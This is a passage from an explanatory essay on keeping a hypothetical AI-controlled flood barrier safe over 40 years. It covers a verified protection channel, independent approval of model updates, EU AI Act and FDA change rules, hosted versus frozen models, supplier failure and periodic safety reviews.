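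Daniels and Tudor recommend such methods over failure statistics. They report a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which the organisers planted 48 errors in the designs of six car functions. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. The tool based on formal methods also found an error that nobody had planted, and did the work 60% to 80% faster. Tudor's company makes that tool, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

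Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a proof covers a description of the system, and the real equipment may differ from that description. No proof about the hypothetical program can show that the gauge is accurate, that a hinge will turn or that the closing level is low enough to protect the town. Daniels and Tudor agree that the main weakness lies in the requirements. They know of no aircraft lost in passenger service because software built to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to follow its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software followed requirements that were dangerous.

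People can also make mistakes in a proof, or in the tool that checks it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, the probability that a proved channel has no faults remains a judgement. That judgement is still valuable because it can supply the initial belief that conservative Bayesian inference and the step-by-step method need.

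The AI is hard to verify, first because engineers cannot state exactly what they would have to prove. They can define "never open the gates while the sea is higher than the river" exactly, but not "recognise every dangerous storm in time", because they train an AI to handle patterns that nobody could write down as rules. Zhao and colleagues note that, despite intense research, engineers cannot prove that the design of machine-learning software is correct, but that conventional checks may work for the simpler safety systems around it.

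If every command from the AI has to pass through the hypothetical channel, engineers can still prove that the channel will block any command that would open the gates while the sea is higher than the water inside. The proof would cover every version of the AI, so it would still hold after retraining. It would not show that the AI will start closing the gates early enough, or that it will leave them in a position from which the channel can still close them.

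## Managing updates, suppliers and handovers

A proof about the protection channel holds only until someone changes something the proof depends on. Over 40 years, people will replace nearly everything at the hypothetical barrier except the concrete. The owner needs a fixed procedure for making changes and a plan for losing the model, the supplier or the experienced staff.

### Approving a change

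Suppose that in April 2041 the supplier offers the hypothetical agency a new model that predicts surges better. The agency could handle the offer in six steps:

1. Record the old version. Staff save the model, settings, software and hardware details with their hashes, then run the old model through a fixed set of 200 storms and keep the results.
2. Assess the effect on the safe state and the protection channel. The new model might leave the gates in positions the channel has never had to deal with, or move them so often that the motors wear out.
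3. Test again. The new model runs through the same 200 storms, then gives advice for a winter while the old one keeps control. Staff also repeat the channel's end-to-end test.
4. Approve or refuse. The person who signs should have had no part in building or requesting the new model.
5. Install it in the calm season and keep the old model ready on its own computer. Staff switch back to the old model once, to make sure they can.
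6. Decide after the first winter whether to keep the new model.

Step 4 follows DeBardeleben's principle that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver. The principle applies to both a supplier selling an update and an AI coding tool that wrote it. A small agency could ask an engineer from another water authority to sign.

Undoing an update can also cause harm. In 2012 a technician at the US trading firm Knight Capital copied new software to seven of eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. Old code on that server began sending unwanted orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order.

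Some changes are easy to overlook because they don't alter the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and its series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. The paper sorts changes into those affecting the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the people responsible. At the hypothetical barrier, raising the closing level by 10 centimetres or sharing a night shift with another site should go through the same six steps.

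Other people's changes can matter just as much. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI to score patients' risk before surgery and a second that sets its alarm thresholds from those scores. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the second may now miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has altered it. The hypothetical barrier's AI depends similarly on the national forecast. If the forecasters stop predicting peaks 10 centimetres too high, an AI that had learned to subtract 10 centimetres will start closing the gates too late. The agency should ask the forecasters to announce such changes and send it trial forecasts in advance.

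A security fix cannot wait for a winter of trials, so the agency can agree in advance on a shorter set of tests, such as the overnight run of 200 storms, and do the rest after installing the fix. It should never update the AI and the protection channel on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program, but the fault was in a configuration file, which the delay did not cover.

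### When the law treats a change as a new system

The EU AI Act treats a system as new after a *substantial modification* and requires a new *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the provider, so the hypothetical agency could take on the supplier's duties if it retrained the model itself.

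A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to describe those changes. An assessor can check a plan to retrain every spring on the previous winter's gauge readings, within stated limits, but would have almost nothing to check in a plan that allowed "improvements to the model".

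It is still hard to tell when an update becomes a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. If a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath a high-risk system, the answer depends on what the original assessment anticipated. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this, but they were still forthcoming in June 2026. If the barrier comes under the Machinery Regulation, a similar definition of substantial modification applies from January 2027. As a rule of thumb, CERRE suggests looking for a new hazard or a higher risk that calls for new protective measures. Under the Commission's guide to EU product law, a new assessment need not repeat tests on anything the change leaves unaffected.

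The Act also requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications as part of their quality management. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the only harmonised standard that had appeared by October 2026 covers quality management.

The definition of a substantial modification also matters to private owners of systems that predate the high-risk duties. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, those duties apply to such a system once its design changes significantly, which the Act's preamble treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. Guidelines listing safety improvements that don't count as substantial modifications would give these owners less reason to avoid changing a design.

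The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a device. The plan must describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress put this into law in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but not binding. The FDA particularly encourages makers of implants and life-supporting devices to discuss a plan with it before they apply.

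Under the American law, a manufacturer may seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under such a plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before those changes. The agency should adopt a similar rule and compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor. Suppose each new model at the hypothetical barrier may close the gates up to two minutes later than the last. After twenty updates, each of which passed, the gates could close 40 minutes later than under the first model. If the sea were rising by 40 centimetres an hour, it would be about 27 centimetres higher by then.

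A plan can only cover changes that somebody can specify in advance, so nobody in 2030 can write a convincing test plan for a kind of model invented in 2045.

### Frozen local models and hosted ones

The number of changes depends largely on who runs the model. A *hosted* model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer decides when to withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. Google kept the second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro available for one year, until September 2025.

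If the hypothetical barrier relied on hosted models that each lasted 22 months, it would need 21 replacements in 40 years. If each lasted one year, it would need 39. These counts assume that the agency adopts every model on its release date. If the agency spent the first six months of each 22-month life testing the model, the barrier would need 29 replacements instead of 21. Even if hosted models lasted five times as long as Claude 3 Opus did, the barrier would need at least four replacements.

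Notice periods are short too. In the Claude 3 period, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice, so a notice sent in early November could take effect in early January, in the middle of the storm season. A hosted model can also disappear with no useful notice. DeBardeleben recounts how the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. A European flood agency whose controller ran on either model would have lost it because of a US decision unrelated to floods.

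The alternative is a *frozen local* model, which runs on the agency's own computer and stays the same until the agency replaces it. This gives the agency much more evidence about each model. With one dangerous high water a year, a hosted model that lasted 22 months would be in use for about two before it was replaced, while a local model frozen for eight years would be in use for eight. Engineers normally support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence about one fixed configuration. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that this no longer works if a third party can update the model without the owner's control.

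The comparison between frozen and hosted models is closer on safety. A frozen model behaves in familiar ways, but the river around it changes as dredgers deepen the channel and the sea rises. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency for *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), and one warned that a disease model built on ten-year-old data no longer represents current risks. A hosted model may benefit from newer data and better methods, but an update that improves its average performance could make it worse in rare storms.

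Security depends on what surrounds the model. A hosted service usually gets fixes quickly, and its developer sees attacks on many customers. But it needs a network link, which an attacker can block or use to break in. A local model can run without one, but the operating system and other programs on its computer still contain flaws that become public over time. Those programs should still be updated even if the model is frozen.

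For the hypothetical barrier, a local model replaced every eight years looks like the better choice. It would mean four replacements, each planned years ahead, with security fixes to the surrounding software in between. A system that has to recognise new computer attacks every week might reasonably use a hosted model, if it has a fallback for when the service stops.

### Faults that arrive on a date

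The dates of some faults can be known years in advance. On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson equipment cut off mobile data on Britain's O2 network, which served up to 32 million people. The hypothetical agency could keep a calendar like this, in which the most useful column shows when work should start.

| Date | What happens at the hypothetical barrier | Start work | How to check |
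|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2031, then yearly | Certificate for the forecast link expires | 60 days before | Let a test certificate expire on a spare computer |
| 7 February 2036 | Counter used to set clocks over a network returns to zero | 2034 | Move a spare computer's clock forward |
| October 2037 | Support for the operating system ends | 2034 | Ask the supplier each year whether the date has moved |
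| 19 January 2038 | 32-bit clocks overflow | 2035 | Move a spare computer's clock forward |
| 21 November 2038 | Week counter in the older GPS signals returns to zero | 2035 | Feed simulated satellite signals to a spare receiver |
| June 2041 | Chief technician retires | 2038 | Have the successor lead a closure by hand |
| 2 May 2056 | The AI's authority to control the gates expires | 2055 | Decide again whether to grant it |

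To fill in the calendar, staff can go through the parts list and find out which dates each item stores and which contracts or certificates it needs. They can also run a spare computer through all 14,610 days of the barrier's life. At ten seconds per simulated day, this takes about 41 hours and may reveal dates nobody thought to list. Because the calendar will still be in use after everyone who started it has gone, reminders should go to a job title instead of a named person, and a second organisation should hold a copy.

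Other faults depend on running time. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 left powered for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power. A counter in every generator control unit would overflow, putting all the units into fail-safe mode at the same time. Moving the clock forward might not reveal such a fault. Staff would have to leave a spare computer on for longer than the real one will ever run between restarts.

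End-of-support dates can change, and the law only partly guarantees support. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, normally requires manufacturers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or longer if the product is expected to be used for longer. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The five-year minimum covers only about an eighth of the barrier's life, so the agency should require a longer support period in the purchase contract.

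### When the supplier goes: Second Sight

One engineer, describing the supplier's position, told Sanderson and colleagues that "whether the stuff works in 10 years, it's not under our control", but the owner or patient is still affected if it stops working.

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people limited vision. A camera in the user's glasses sent pictures to a small wearable computer, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped producing the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, laid off most of its staff in 2020, and merged with another company in 2022. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* magazine in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or upgrades. A working implant could become useless when the external computer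 broke, and removing it required surgery.

This could happen without any part of the Argus II failing, because the patients depended on a company they could not replace. Barrier owners face the same risk over a longer period. A hypothetical supplier with a 3% chance each year of closing or abandoning the product has about a 70% chance of doing so within 40 years. Four arrangements would help, and an owner has to make all of them while the supplier is still healthy.

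The first is *code escrow*, in which the supplier deposits its source code with an independent custodian, who releases it if the supplier fails. In the Second Sight case, escrow would have given another firm the code to work from. But code is of little use without the tools that build it, people who understand it and the legal right to change it. A regulator may also have to approve any change to an implant. Once a year, the custodian should build the program from the deposit alone and run it.

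Keeping spare parts can delay the need to replace a system. Suppose the hypothetical barrier has 20 identical controllers, each of which fails about once in 50 years. Over 15 years the agency should expect six failures, and ten spares would give it about a 96% chance of having enough. This calculation assumes that the controllers fail independently, so it would not hold if they all contained the same weak capacitor. Spares also age in storage, so staff need to power them up and test them periodically.

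Money is the part of a handover plan that owners most easily leave out. If another firm would charge €6 million at today's prices to take over the software in year 15, the agency could set aside €400,000 a year. But if costs rise by 2% a year, the bill will be about €8.1 million by then. The fund has to grow with prices, and it must be protected from the supplier's creditors and the agency's next budget cut.

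The last arrangement is a named successor, a firm that has agreed to take over from the main supplier. This agreement is of little use if the successor's engineers have never seen the system. The agency could pay the successor to make one small update every few years without the main supplier's help, and could check at the same time that the successor is still in business. If Rijkswaterstaat had done this for the Maeslant barrier's software, it might have had more than one firm to choose from in 2011.

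A patient about to have surgery isn't in a position to demand these arrangements as a public agency can, so for implants it would make more sense for the regulator or the insurer to require them before the first operation.

### The ten-year review of nuclear plants

Small changes can add up to a system that nobody approved as a whole. Nuclear regulators in many countries deal with this through a *periodic safety review*, usually every ten years, which is the longest interval EU law allows. The operator must compare the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it opened.

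The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide lists 14 subjects for the review, including the plant's design, its actual condition, ageing, hazards such as floods and earthquakes, experience at other plants, procedures, staffing and emergency planning. Reviewers then assess all the findings together, because several weaknesses that are each tolerable alone may be unacceptable in combination.

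The operator carries out the review because it knows the plant best. The regulator provides most of the independent scrutiny. It agrees the scope at the start, examines the findings and decides whether the plant may continue operating. If the review uncovers an immediate danger, the operator should act at once instead of waiting for the final report. Otherwise, the review usually produces a list of improvements with deadlines. In 2011, after the third ten-year review of a reactor at Fessenheim, the French regulator allowed ten more years of operation only if the owner thickened the concrete floor beneath the reactor by June 2013, so that it would slow molten fuel in an accident.

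Instead of these reviews, the US regulator relies on continuous inspection and a separate examination when a plant applies to extend its licence. Continuous inspection can reveal a leaking valve sooner, but inspectors who check a plant against its existing licence have less reason to ask whether the licence is still strict enough. AI systems need both continuous inspection and periodic reviews. Reviews every ten years would be too infrequent on their own, because five hosted models could be introduced and retired in that time.

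At the hypothetical barrier, each new model would go through the six-step procedure, and a full review every ten years would cover what that procedure leaves out. The reviewers would work out the safe state again for the current sea level, shipping and town. They would compare the present AI with the original, test the protection channel from gauge to gates, and try to reconstruct an old closure from the records alone. They would also examine the supplier's finances, the escrow deposit and the calendar of dated faults. The agency could do most of this work, and a regulator and engineers from another country's barriers would check it. None of the checkers should receive money from the supplier.

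The regulator would need the power to suspend the AI's control of the gates, and the agency should know in advance what would trigger a suspension. Triggers might include a protection channel that staff have not fixed within a week of a failed test, or a model that nobody can identify from the records. For less urgent findings, a retrofit deadline would be enough.

A sensible regulator would hesitate to use this power if the staff could no longer close the gates by hand, so the reviewers should watch an unannounced manual closure led by whoever is on duty that night. If the hypothetical agency has 12 operators and closes the gates by hand once a year, each operator would lead a closure only once in 12 years, which is too seldom to stay competent. Monthly simulator practice could provide much of the missing practice, but it can't reproduce problems such as a jammed hatch in the dark.

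### Retiring the system

The hypothetical agency should keep the old AI and its protection channel in working order until their replacements have worked through at least one winter. After that, leaving the old system connected is a risk. Staff should remove its cables to the motors, cancel its accounts and certificates, and find out who else was using its output. The port, for example, may have based its timetable on the AI's forecasts without telling the agency.

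The records have to last longer than the machine. Before switching the recorder off, staff should add a last entry, send the final root hash to the outside holders and copy the log to its long-term archive. Someone who never worked on the system should then open the archive, find a particular closure and replay it. The archive also needs its own owner and budget, because nobody will have a daily reason to look after the archive once the barrier is gone. Nuclear operators commonly set money aside for dismantling while their plants are still earning, and a barrier's owner could pay for the archive in the same way.

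Retiring a protection channel also gives engineers a rare chance to learn what its proof tests missed. The channel no longer protects anyone, so they can test it to destruction. They could run its batteries under load until they fail, cut open the relays, and count the dormant faults that the last test did not detect. US researchers have studied ageing in a similar way, by cutting samples from the closed Zion nuclear plant. If engineers retiring a channel found four faults that the last yearly test should have revealed, the agency would have reason to change that test before relying on it for the next channel.
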